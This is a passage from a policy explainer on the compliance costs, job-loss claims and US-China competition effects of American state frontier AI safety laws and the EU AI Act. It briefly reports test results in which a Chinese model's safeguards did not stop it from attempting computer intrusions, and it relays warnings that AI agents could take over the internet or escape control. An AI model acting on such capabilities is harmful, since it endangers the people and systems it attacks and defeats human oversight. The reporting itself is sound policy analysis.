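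Those percentages look small partly because the group counted the full price of the chips, which a company can reuse for its next model. It may be fairer to compare the cost of compliance with the cost of a single training run. *SB 53 FAQs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites expert estimates that a run at California's threshold costs in the high tens of millions of dollars. Compliance would add roughly 2% to that cost.

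The Future Society estimated the cost of complying with a European Parliament draft of the AI Act, which it considered the most demanding version under negotiation. The final Act differs, so the estimate is a rough guide to the cost of complying today. It excludes work that developers were already doing, such as training their models not to produce harmful text.

### The €400,000 estimate

Critics of the AI Act more often quote a figure of €400,000 per company, which concerns a different part of the law, the heavy duties on "high-risk" AI systems such as software that decides who gets into a school. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consulting firms estimated the cost of those duties. They found that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it.

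The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, then warned of costs of up to €400,000. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* applied that figure to a typical small or mid-sized business that "deploys" a high-risk system. CEPS replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that only providers of high-risk systems, not every business that uses one, need a quality management system. CEPS suspected that the center had added the highest cost of setting up a quality management system to a year's maintenance. That sum is the first-year cost for a company that had no quality management system before, and a second product would cost it less.

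The claim that the Act adds 17% to the cost of AI comes from the same study. CEPS says the 17% applies only to high-risk systems, which it assumed were a tenth of all AI systems, and that only companies that did not already meet any of the requirements would face the full increase.

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, a 2026 research paper, still cites the old figure of €400,000 as the upper estimate for some types of AI system. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* puts the cost higher, at €320,000 to €600,000 at first and up to €150,000 a year afterward for a 50-person company that makes a high-risk tool.

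Costs like these could seriously hurt a small company, and CEPS accepts that they matter. Some American bills would have a similar effect. *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill* (Rinehart, 2025), which again relies on chatbots' estimates, puts the cost of a California proposal on automated decisions at $2 million to $6 million per firm over ten years. But that bill covers ordinary businesses, so its cost is weak evidence of what frontier safety laws would cost.

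### The same bill for Anthropic and a start-up

A developer that releases three frontier models in a year might spend about $6.4 million on compliance. The Future Society's figures suggest that testing and documenting each model for Europe costs about $1.6 million. State paperwork would add $1.1 million, which is Rinehart's highest first-year estimate at the highest wage, and an outside auditor would add $500,000. Rounding the total up to $10 million leaves room for errors in these estimates.

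Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a commentary on the company's application to sell shares to the public. If the fourth quarter matches the third, Anthropic will take in more than $45 billion in 2026, even without counting the first quarter. The $10 million would be about 0.02% of the year's revenue, or what the company takes in every two hours.

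| Company | Yearly revenue | $10 million as a share of revenue | What the state laws require of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Over $45 billion | 0.02% | Full duties, if one of its models is above 10²⁶ operations |
| Developer just over the revenue threshold | $500 million | 2% | Full duties |
| Start-up that trains a model above 10²⁶ operations | $50 million | 20% | A report on each model, and reports of serious incidents |
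| Start-up that builds on another company's model | $50 million | 20% | Nothing |

A start-up that had to pay the full $10 million would lose a fifth of its revenue, which could well put it out of business. The state laws prevent this by exempting the start-up from most of the work. The remaining model and incident reports would take 110 to 160 hours a year, according to Claude's list, and cost at most about $63,000, or roughly 0.1% of revenue. The training run alone could cost more than the start-up earns in a year.

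The opponents' complaint about small companies would be right if there were no exemptions. But the exemptions shift part of the problem to developers at the $500 million revenue threshold, who would pay about 90 times as large a share of their revenue as Anthropic. That share, 2%, is noticeable but probably bearable for a company that can afford to train such models. A company with $490 million in revenue might still hesitate to grow past the threshold.

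Europe protects small developers less, because its full duties begin at 10²⁵ training operations, whatever the company's revenue. If a training run at 10²⁶ costs in the high tens of millions of dollars, one at 10²⁵ might cost less than $10 million, which some start-ups can afford. By The Future Society's figures, compliance for a model of that size would cost just under €1 million, or about 2% of the start-up's revenue and more than a tenth of what it spent on the training run.

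The largest companies don't seem to find the state laws expensive. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

### What a second or third state law adds

The three state laws overlap heavily, so complying with a second or third takes much less work than complying with the first. A developer that has written a safety framework for California can publish it in New York and Illinois with few changes and use one model report in all three states. Crowell & Moring concludes that the three states have in effect created a national compliance standard.

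New York's law adds some work. Large developers must keep the state informed of their ownership, and they will deal with a new AI office in the Department of Financial Services. Their lawyers will also have to check the law for small differences from California's. But both states let a developer rely on incident reports it already makes to the federal government, if it sends the state a copy.

Claude's task list gives a rough upper limit on the cost of complying with a second law. It includes 310 to 410 hours a year for reporting to the government, handling incidents and legal support. A developer that had to repeat all of that work for New York would spend about $120,000 to $160,000 a year at the highest wage. The true cost should be lower, because a company does not need a second team to watch for the same incidents.

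Illinois also requires an audit, which probably costs more than everything else in a second or third law. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on July 7, 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, but the audit requirement does not start until January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. California considered a similar delay for its own audit requirement before dropping the requirement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wanted to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. Fees could be high if developers all need auditors before there are enough auditors to meet demand.

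An audit requirement adds costs because it makes a rule stricter, so a single national rule that required audits would add costs too. The draft Great American AI Act would require two audits a year, while Illinois requires one, so a large developer could pay more under the Act than under the three state laws it would replace.

The patchwork could still become expensive. If twenty more states passed near copies of these laws, they might add $2.4 million to $3.2 million a year at the ceiling rate. That would be negligible for Anthropic, but a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend about 0.5% to 0.6% of it on work that makes nobody safer. Conflicting laws could cost far more than copies, because if one state required a test that another state's rules made difficult, the developer might have to change the model itself instead of just doing more paperwork. So far the three states have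 avoided such conflicts.

### Costs the estimates leave out

Delay could cost far more than the $10 million total in the worked example. Anthropic took in about $183 million a day in the third quarter. If a new model would raise its revenue by 5%, holding the model back for a week would cost about $64 million. Even without an approval process, the state laws could cause a short delay, because developers must publish their report on a new model by the day of release. A developer that finishes the report late must postpone the release or break the law.

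The estimates mostly cover the cost of describing and checking safety measures, rather than the cost of the measures themselves. Protecting a model's weights from professional thieves costs much more than describing the protection. Large developers already have strong reasons to protect such valuable property, so the laws may add little to their security spending. A company with poor security would have to spend more, but it would also need the improvements most.

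The figures also leave out the costs that developers pass on to their customers. Businesses that build on frontier models could face higher prices even though they have no duties of their own, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms for New York. If Anthropic passed on the whole $10 million in proportion to each customer's spending, a start-up that pays $5 million a year for Claude would pay about $1,100 more.

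Customers have more to lose if a developer delays a model or withholds it from some places, since they may have planned around it. Mandatory documentation could also save customers money. The draft whose costs The Future Society estimated would have required developers to give clear instructions to businesses that build on their models, to help those businesses meet their own duties under the Act.

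## Where do the job-loss figures come from, and do they hold up?

The best-known job-loss figures come from economic models rather than counts of lost jobs. For the most quoted one, researchers assumed that a Colorado law on the use of AI in decisions such as hiring and lending would raise business costs by 1%, then used a model to estimate the resulting job losses. Colorado replaced the law before it took effect. The figures that opponents quote most often, from Colorado, California and the US Chamber of Commerce, all concern laws of this kind, so they provide very little evidence about how frontier safety laws would affect jobs.

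### Colorado's 40,000 jobs

Colorado passed SB 24-205 in 2024. It covered AI systems that make or substantially influence "consequential decisions" about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. Businesses that used such systems would have had to assess them regularly for the risk of discrimination, tell people when AI was involved, and let them appeal.

In August 2025 the Common Sense Institute (2025), a Colorado research group that promotes free enterprise, projected that the state would have roughly 40,000 fewer jobs and nearly $7 billion less output in 2030 because of the law. To get these figures, Young, McKennie and Hereford (2025) assumed in *Unintended Costs*, the full version of the study, that the law would raise production costs by 1% in finance, real estate, health care, education, insurance and legal services. Health care accounts for about 13,300 of the lost jobs,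 real estate for about 11,000 and finance for nearly 10,000.

Young and colleagues chose the 1% rise in costs because they considered it conservative, had little data, and wanted to show that even a small cost could do serious damage. They did not derive it from an analysis of what the law required. Choosing a figure this way is reasonable for illustrating a risk, but the result only shows what a 1% rise in costs would do to Colorado, not whether the law would have raised costs by that much.

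The 40,000 jobs "lost" are the difference in 2030 between two forecasts for 2026 to 2036, one with the extra cost and one without it. They therefore include jobs that employers would never create as well as jobs they would cut. The difference is still large. Colorado added 22,100 jobs in 2024, so 40,000 is nearly two years of growth at that pace.

### How a model turns a cost into lost jobs

Young and colleagues used software from Regional Economic Models, Inc. (REMI), which represents a state's economy as a system of linked equations. The user enters a rise in costs for an industry. In the model, firms in that industry raise prices or accept lower profits, so they lose customers to rivals in other states and invest less. They need fewer workers, their suppliers lose orders, and local shops lose sales because fewer people are earning wages. The software adds up these effects and compares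 the result with the baseline.

In one of the study's smaller estimates, Young and colleagues assumed that employers would spend 10% more on human resources technology, an extra $99.4 million in total. Their model then projected 1,290 fewer jobs in 2026 and 1,480 fewer in 2030, or about one job for every $67,000 to $77,000 of extra cost.

The estimated job losses are almost exactly proportional to the assumption behind them. When Young and colleagues assumed that AI-related job growth would fall by 5%, 10% or 15%, they got losses of 2,734, 5,468 and 8,206 jobs. If the headline estimate scales the same way, halving the assumed cost increase from 1% to 0.5% would halve the loss to about 20,000 jobs and $3.5 billion in output. An increase of 0.1% would eliminate about 4,000 jobs, and an increase of 2% about 80,000. The reliability of the headline estimate therefore depends on whether the 1%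 assumption is accurate.

The same study contains several other estimates for the same law:

| What the study assumed | Jobs missing in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Growth in venture capital investment falls by 17% | 328 |
| Growth in venture capital investment falls by 39.6% | 764 |
| Spending on human-resources technology rises by 10% | 1,480 |
| The technology sector's contribution to economic growth falls by about 40% | 30,359 |
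| Production costs rise by 1% in six industries | About 40,000 |

The largest estimate is more than 100 times the smallest. The estimates measure different effects, so they don't have to agree, but public debate has mostly focused on the two at the bottom of the table.

The estimate of 30,359 jobs has the weaker basis of the two. Young and colleagues started with a 2018 study by Jia, Jin and Wagman, which found that the average venture capital deal in Europe raised 39.6% less money after the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, took effect. Young and colleagues applied that percentage to venture capital in Colorado and got 764 missing jobs. They then applied roughly the same percentage to the whole technology sector's contribution to the state's growth, which made the loss about 40 times larger. This second step requires a much stronger assumption, because most technology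 workers' wages come from their employers' sales rather than from venture capital, and Young and colleagues offer no separate evidence for it.

### What happened to the Colorado law

Colorado replaced SB 24-205 in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes the new law, SB 26-189, as much narrower. It drops the impact assessments and risk management policies, which were probably the most expensive duties for businesses that use AI. Those businesses must still tell people when they use automated tools for important decisions. Someone who gets a bad result can correct wrong data and ask for a human to review the decision.

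The new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. In July the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal law might override even this version.

Since the original law never took effect, nobody can check the 40,000 figure against what happened. The Colorado Sun opinion piece *Colorado’s AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (June 30, 2026) still cited an estimate that the 2024 law had put 30,000 jobs and $5.5 billion of the state's economy at risk.

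### The Chamber's 713,000 jobs

In November 2025, the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, extended the Colorado study to the whole nation (Crenshaw and Richards, 2025). It estimated that the country could lose 92,000 jobs if rules like Colorado's applied everywhere and slowed small businesses' investment in AI by 0.17%. If the rules lowered productivity by 1%, the country could lose up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP by 2030.

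Crenshaw and Richards write that the Common Sense Institute "projects" a 1% fall in productivity in Colorado, but the 1% is an assumption the institute borrowed from the James Madison Institute, a free-market group in Florida. The James Madison Institute had used it to estimate that AI regulation would cost Florida's economy $38 billion. Young and colleagues applied the same assumption to Colorado and acknowledged that the Florida estimate rested on it alone. The assumption then became the basis of a forecast for the United States.

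The assumed loss is also very large. Young and colleagues cite estimates that AI will add between 0.1% and 1.5% to productivity growth. Losing 1% would wipe out the gain at the low end of that range and two-thirds of it at the high end. A law like Colorado's could hardly do that, because it doesn't cover most uses of AI. Writing code with AI, for instance, doesn't involve a consequential decision about anybody. Young and colleagues themselves write that the law would leave most job-related tasks unaffected.

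The smaller figure is harder to assess because Crenshaw and Richards do not explain the 0.17%. It may come from the 17% fall in European venture capital deals that the Colorado study used, but 17% is a hundred times 0.17%.

Applying a state study's estimate to the whole country can also overstate job losses. In the Colorado model, part of the loss is business that moves to other states. If every state had the same rules, that business would have no cheaper state to move to, and some of the jobs would stay where they were.

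### California's official estimate

California's rules on automated decisions come with an official job estimate because the state requires its agencies to estimate the economic effects of any major regulation before adopting it. The California Privacy Protection Agency wrote the rules as part of a larger package for businesses that handle personal data. The package also requires cybersecurity audits and privacy risk assessments.

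Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, expected the first draft to cost businesses $3.5 billion in 2027, its first year. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2024) attributes $835 million of that to the rules on automated decisions. Behnke and colleagues put the costs into a model of the state's economy that serves much the same purpose as REMI's. In the model, businesses responded to the costs by cutting $31 billion of investment, which left the state with 98,000 fewer jobs than in the baseline.

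Unlike the Colorado study, this one also counted the savings from audits and risk assessments, which should prevent some cybercrime and leave businesses and households with more money to spend. As those savings grew, the projected job losses turned into gains. A review by the California Department of Finance (2024) reports a loss of up to 126,000 jobs in 2030 and a gain of 241,000 in 2036.

CalChamber, a business group that opposes the rules, emphasizes the losses. Its *California Privacy Protection Agency’s Overreach Will Drive Up Costs & Stifle Innovation* cites "more than 100,000 job losses" from the agency's own estimates. Its *Proposed Privacy Regulations Will Hurt Business, Consumers* (2024) reports a critique that the agency had understated the costs and overstated the savings.

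CalChamber has good reason to doubt the gains. The Department of Finance broadly accepted the method but asked the agency to justify the effects on investment. In the model, investment falls by 5.5% in 2027 but ends up nearly 36% higher by 2036. It is hard to believe that privacy rules and security audits could raise investment across California by more than a third. But the early job losses depend on the same model of how investment responds, so there is reason to doubt them too.

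The California Privacy Protection Agency then narrowed the rules. Those on automated decisions now apply only when the technology replaces human judgment or comes close to it, and the agency expects them to cover about 5,200 businesses. It published new estimates in its *Final Statement of Reasons* and *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*. LAist, a Los Angeles news outlet, reported the new first-year cost of the rules on automated decisions.

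| | First estimate (2024) | Revised estimate (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| First-year cost of the rules on automated decisions | $835 million | $143 million |
| Cost of the whole package over ten years | $9.7 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Benefits over ten years | $186 billion | $282 billion |
| Jobs lost in the first year | 98,000 | 92,000 |
| Jobs gained by the tenth year | 233,000 | 358,000 |

The agency expected its changes to cut the package's first-year cost by 64%, according to the National Law Review (2025), but its estimate of first-year job losses fell by only 6%. If that estimate had fallen by 64% too, it would have been about 35,000. The changes also delay some of the savings from reduced cybercrime, but that explains little of the gap, because first-year costs minus first-year savings still fell by nearly 90%, from about $2 billion to $250 million.

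Even if the estimate of 92,000 lost jobs were right, most of the losses would have nothing to do with AI. Cybersecurity audits account for 71% of the ten-year cost, and the rules on automated decisions account for 9%. If job losses were proportional to costs, the rules on automated decisions would cause about 8,000 of them. The package took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency, but the projected losses do not begin until 2028, so it is too early to test the projection.

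California's costs also offer a rough check on Colorado's 1%. At the jobs-per-dollar rate in the human-resources estimate, losing 40,000 jobs in 2030 corresponds to costs of about $2.7 billion a year. California, which has more than six times as many people as Colorado, expects its rules on automated decisions and its risk assessments to cost about $107 million a year in total. The comparison is loose because Colorado's law covered more kinds of business, some industries lose more jobs per dollar than others, and Young and colleagues meant the 1% to include the efficiency that firms would lose by using less AI. But those differences would have to explain a 25-fold gap, so the 1% was probably much too high.

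### What the estimates mean for frontier safety laws

The estimated job losses are large because so many businesses use AI. A small cost for every bank, hospital and landlord in a state adds up to billions of dollars, which the models convert into tens of thousands of lost jobs. Frontier safety laws, by contrast, apply to only a handful of developers.

The Colorado model can still give a rough idea of scale. If five developers each spent $10 million a year on compliance, a deliberately high figure, the total would be $50 million. At one job for every $67,000, that would eliminate about 750 jobs out of roughly 160 million nationwide. This estimate is probably too high, because the rate includes business lost to other states, and some of the money would pay for new jobs in testing, auditing and law.

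A safety law could lead to far greater job losses if it kept useful models off the market, because businesses throughout the economy would have to wait for tools that might help them grow. The three state laws should have little effect of this kind because they do not make developers wait for approval, but a licensing system with long queues might have a large effect. To estimate it, economists would need to know how long the delays would last and how much the delayed models would be worth to the businesses waiting for them, and the Colorado and California studies cover neither.

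### Could slower AI adoption save jobs?

Opponents of regulation usually assume that using less AI means fewer jobs, but many workers fear that AI will replace them. If the workers are right, a law that slowed the spread of AI could preserve some jobs, at least for a while.

The Colorado study partly supports them. Young and colleagues expected the law to make businesses rely more on human labor, which they counted as a cost. When they modeled a 1% loss of productivity, employment rose at first because firms needed more people to produce the same amount, then fell as business moved to more productive states. So even in a study that opponents of regulation cite, slower adoption can raise employment before lowering it.

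Business groups reply that the long run matters more. The Texas Association of Business made this argument after Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on AI and data centers, pointing out that electricity and computers both eliminated many jobs but created whole new industries. Crenshaw and Richards add that 82% of small businesses that use AI increased their workforce last year. The figure doesn't prove AI caused the hiring, since growing businesses may be more likely to buy new tools. The history is encouraging about total employment, but someone who loses a job at 50 may never get a job in the new industries.

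So far the clearest signs of harm are among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations than in other occupations since late 2022, according to the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026), but total headcount has not noticeably dropped. Employers may be hiring fewer beginners while keeping their existing staff, which a count of layoffs would miss.

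Both sides can use figures from Goldman Sachs, the investment bank. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that the bank counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. The bank also estimated that construction work tied to data centers was 319,000 jobs above its usual trend. Subtracting the first figure from the second doesn't show that AI created 111,000 jobs, because the two measure different things. The first is a total of layoffs over three and a half years, based on employers' own explanations, and it includes people who have since found other work. The second is the number of extra jobs at one time, many of which will end when construction finishes. Few laid-off graphic designers become data center electricians, so the jobs also go to different people.

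A frontier safety law would do little to protect existing jobs. The state laws leave an employer free to replace its customer service staff with AI. Rules on how employers use AI, or on layoff notice, would affect those workers much more directly.

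## Would regulation send AI development elsewhere or give China the lead?

The safety laws that American states have passed so far are unlikely to send AI development elsewhere or give China the lead. A developer that leaves California generally still has to follow the state's rules to keep its customers there, and publishing the documents these laws require takes little time. A law that made developers wait months for approval, or stop training new models, could erase much of the United States' lead over China.

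### Would AI companies move?

A state can generally regulate what companies sell within its borders, even if they make it elsewhere. In 2023 the US Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all of the state's pork comes from other states. New York's frontier safety law similarly covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate in the state. A developer that moved its offices from New York to Texas would still have to comply unless it also stopped serving New Yorkers.

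Giving up those customers would cost far more than compliance. If California provided just 1% of Anthropic's revenue, the company would lose about $450 million a year by leaving that market. It would save less than $10 million, a high estimate of the cost of complying with all three state laws and Europe's rules together.

Developers also have reasons to stay where they are. Researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area can change employers without moving, and California courts refuse to enforce most agreements that would stop them from joining a competitor. Most private AI investment is also American. Caixin Global (2026), summarizing Stanford University's AI Index, puts the US total at $285.9 billion.

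Companies can move computing more easily than people. Data centers need land and a lot of electricity, which is why xAI built its largest one in Memphis and OpenAI's best-known site is in Abilene, Texas. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article about the AI race, Anthropic warned the White House in March 2025 that developers might have to relocate overseas, citing a shortage of energy rather than regulation.

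Companies that threatened to leave over regulation have mostly stayed. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave, and OpenAI has since opened several European offices. Elon Musk announced in 2024 that he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X from California to Texas, but he blamed a state law on gender identity in schools. The next month he endorsed California's SB 1047, the strictest AI safety bill in the country.

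No major developer is known to have left California because of SB 53 in the law's first eleven months. Anthropic had endorsed the law, and xAI complied by publishing a brief framework. But eleven months is a short time, and a company that shifted its hiring to another state would attract less attention than one that moved its headquarters.

Surveys probably overstate how likely companies are to relocate. In one that Abiri cites, 43% of British technology founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. But considering a move is easier than making one, and the founders' concerns included finding AI specialists and raising money to grow. Shallow capital markets and restrictive immigration rules may also explain more of Europe's weakness in technology than its digital laws do.

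Companies have more reason to move when a law depends on where they do the work. OpenAI told the British government in 2025 that developers choose where to train models partly based on how clear and easy to follow the rules are. It was discussing copyright law, which generally applies to copying done within a country, so training a model abroad may avoid it. A moratorium on data centers or a required permit for training would create the same incentive to move. Legislators could weaken it by applying the rule to any model sold in the country, including models trained abroad.

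### The argument that China would win

David Sacks made the argument in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivaled the best American ones. He wrote that President Biden's order on AI had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same." President Trump made it more briefly in September 2026, when he played down calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins," as Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*.

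Some Democrats also warn that slowing AI would help China. In *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation* (2026), Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, argued against a moratorium on building data centers, writing, "Slowing innovation will ensure that China writes the rules for the next century." Such a moratorium would restrict AI far more than a safety framework does. Liccardo also rejected what he called Trump's "all-gas approach."

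Competition with China is a good reason to oppose an AI law only if the law would meaningfully delay American developers, their lead is short enough for that delay to matter, and being first would make the United States safer.

### How much time would a law cost?

A fixed delay reduces the lead only once. Suppose a law made every American model wait a month for testing. Each model would come out a month late, but the delays would not add up as long as developers could train the next model while they waited. A seven-month lead would shrink to six months and stay there.

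A law that slowed research itself would do more damage over time. If American developers worked 10% more slowly, they would make 10.8 months of progress in a year and lose 1.2 months of their lead. A seven-month lead would disappear in a little under six years if Chinese developers kept to their present pace. But Chinese developers would probably slow down somewhat too, because they learn from American models, partly through distillation (training one model on the answers of another).

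The three state laws should cause much shorter delays than those in either example, because nobody has to approve a release and the paperwork occupies a tiny share of a large developer's staff. The first premise is much stronger as an argument against a licensing agency, since a three-month wait for approval would use up over 40% of a seven-month lead.

### How far ahead is the United States?

Recent estimates of the American lead over China range from almost nothing to eight months. Epoch AI compares when each country's models reached the same level on an index that combines many tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), runs its own tests, some of them private. The company Artificial Analysis (2026) publishes an index of AI models' scores, and the Chinese entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (祁瑞峰, 2026) discusses the latest edition in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are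 American models ahead again?"). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-owned newspaper China Daily, gives one of the smallest estimates.

| Date | Comparison | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to late 2025 | Best models of each country (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| April 2026 | Best models of each country (Stanford, via Caixin Global) | 2.7% |
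| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, by the US government's tests (CAISI) | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, by DeepSeek's own figures (CAISI) | About 2 months |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 (Artificial Analysis) | 3 points |
| October 2026 | Best models of each country (China Daily) | About 3% |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 (Qi) | 18 points (47 against 65) |

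The percentages and points do not convert directly into time. A 3% gap could take a few weeks or half a year to close, depending on how fast scores are rising. On an easy test, even a much weaker model may score nearly as well as the leader.

CAISI avoids some of this problem by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task. The difference between them determines the model's chance of solving the task. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so on a task that the DeepSeek model had a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

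Estimates in months also have a weakness, because developers release models at intervals. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 explains that a Chinese model usually falls between two American ones. Matching it to the older one makes the gap look longer than matching it to the newer one does. The blogger prefers to fit smooth trend lines to both countries' results, as CAISI does.

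The jump from 3 points in July to 18 in December does not show that the gap grew sixfold, because Artificial Analysis revised its index in late October. It added harder reasoning, real software engineering, scientific research and more private tests. Qi reports that the same Kimi model ranked fourth in the world on the old version and twelfth on the new one. He thinks the new version is the better guide because it measures the long, difficult work that people now want from AI.

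CAISI found the same pattern with DeepSeek's model, which did worse on tests that the company had not chosen to report. The American lead is therefore probably several months, and larger on hard work than on familiar tests. That is short enough for a long approval process to matter. Samm Sacks, a Johns Hopkins University researcher, calls the gap "narrow and fragile" in the Associated Press article *As the world debates the risks of AI, China closes the technology gap* (2026).

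### China regulates AI too

China regulates its AI developers, although David Sacks suggested that it leaves them alone. Since August 2023, it has required companies to register their algorithms and pass a security assessment before they offer many generative AI services to the public, and the services must reflect "core socialist values." No American state requires anything like this before release, and Biden's order mainly required developers of the largest models to report to the government.

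China's approval rules have delayed some releases. Baidu, one of the country's largest technology companies, waited about six months to release its chatbot Ernie while regulators assessed it, according to Abiri. That is nearly as long as the average American lead over China. Approvals then became much faster, and China had registered 346 generative AI services by March 2025. Chinese developers narrowed the gap with the United States during the same period, so a country can evidently catch up while requiring approval.

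Beijing has also tried not to slow its own companies too much. The final 2023 rules dropped a draft requirement for all such services to get a license in advance, and they do not cover models that companies use only internally. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Abiri cites, argues that this lenient approach may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

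Much of China's AI regulation concerns political speech, which has little to do with catastrophes. When British and American government testers examined the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026, its safeguards did not stop it from trying to break into computer systems, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The claim that China has no AI rules is false, but its existing rules don't show that it would accept strict limits on dangerous abilities.

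### Does winning the race make a country safer?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues against giving up safety rules to win the AI race, a policy he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice." He accepts that leads in AI are small, but denies that they last, that safety rules have to slow developers much, and that racing ahead without safeguards makes a country safer. If each country drops its rules because it fears the other, he argues, both end up with dangerous technology and neither gains a lasting advantage.

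Abiri's argument relies heavily on how quickly AI capabilities spread. On a popular ranking in which people compare chatbots' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and attracted about twelve times as much private investment. Capabilities spread because researchers change jobs, companies publish their methods and models, and better algorithms let a follower do the same work with fewer chips. A country that drops its safeguards would therefore accept lasting risks for a few months' advantage.

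The risks he has in mind also cross borders. He expects AI to help first with cyberattacks and disinformation, then with biological weapons, and eventually to become hard for anyone to control. An American company that skips safety work to release a model sooner may soon give hostile governments and criminals the same abilities. A pathogen designed with an American model would be as dangerous to Americans as one designed with a Chinese model.

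The best answer to Abiri is that a country that always stays seven months ahead has a lasting advantage. Each American model loses its lead within months, but by then American developers have usually released a better one. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American.

A seven-month lead can matter a great deal in cybersecurity. In the British and American tests, the strongest American models gained full control of the target software in about 20 of 41 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. A country with the better model can find and repair its own weaknesses before a rival can exploit them. But K3 completed a simulated attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts, and its developer planned to publish the weights that month, so defenders had little time to use their head start.

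The lead could also grow. Anthropic argues that democracies have a large advantage in computing power and can keep it by restricting chip exports. The Decoder reports that Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will supply 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But Chinese developers can smuggle in chips or rent them abroad, so they have more computing power than Huawei alone supplies. Qi also suggests that AI systems may increasingly improve their own successors, which could turn a lead of a few months into a much larger one.

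These are good reasons to value the lead, but they don't justify opposing every safety law. A disclosure law barely reduces the lead, and a law that improves security could help preserve it. If a foreign government steals a model's weights, the lead in that model disappears immediately. California's law requires large developers to explain how they prevent such theft, although a vague explanation may satisfy the law.

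Chip policy probably affects the AI race with China much more than disclosure rules do. In Senate testimony, Chhabra (2025), who leads Anthropic's national security policy, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor in whether China catches up. Anthropic is not a neutral source, since it would benefit from weaker Chinese competitors. Still, a politician who opposes safety disclosure rules because of China should care at least as much about chip exports.

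### Could both countries slow down together?

The China argument is strongest against proposals to slow AI development deliberately, such as the one in Amodei's September 2026 essay. He warned that swarms of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months, and acknowledged that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined Altman and Musk in supporting the general idea. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) also quotes Altman as saying that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia preferred to let each company set its own pace.

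Representative Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House committee responsible for AI legislation, called it "extremely naive and extremely dangerous" to limit America and expect China to follow, according to White in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers*. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who wants to pause the most advanced research, replied that this is "not an arms race that you win" but one "that we need to end."

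Guthrie is right that China might let the United States slow down alone and use the time to catch up. But a mutual slowdown need not depend on altruism, because each country could agree to slow down only if the other did, and resume if it caught the other cheating. Both would need a reliable way to check. Large data centers are hard to hide because they use so much electricity, but an inspector outside the building cannot easily tell whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Better algorithms also make checking harder, because developers need less computing power to build an equally capable model.

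The United States could also slow down a little without an agreement. With a seven-month lead, American companies could spend six extra weeks on safety and remain more than five months ahead. They could do this only once or twice before the lead became very small, and they would need to agree among themselves or trust each other not to take advantage.

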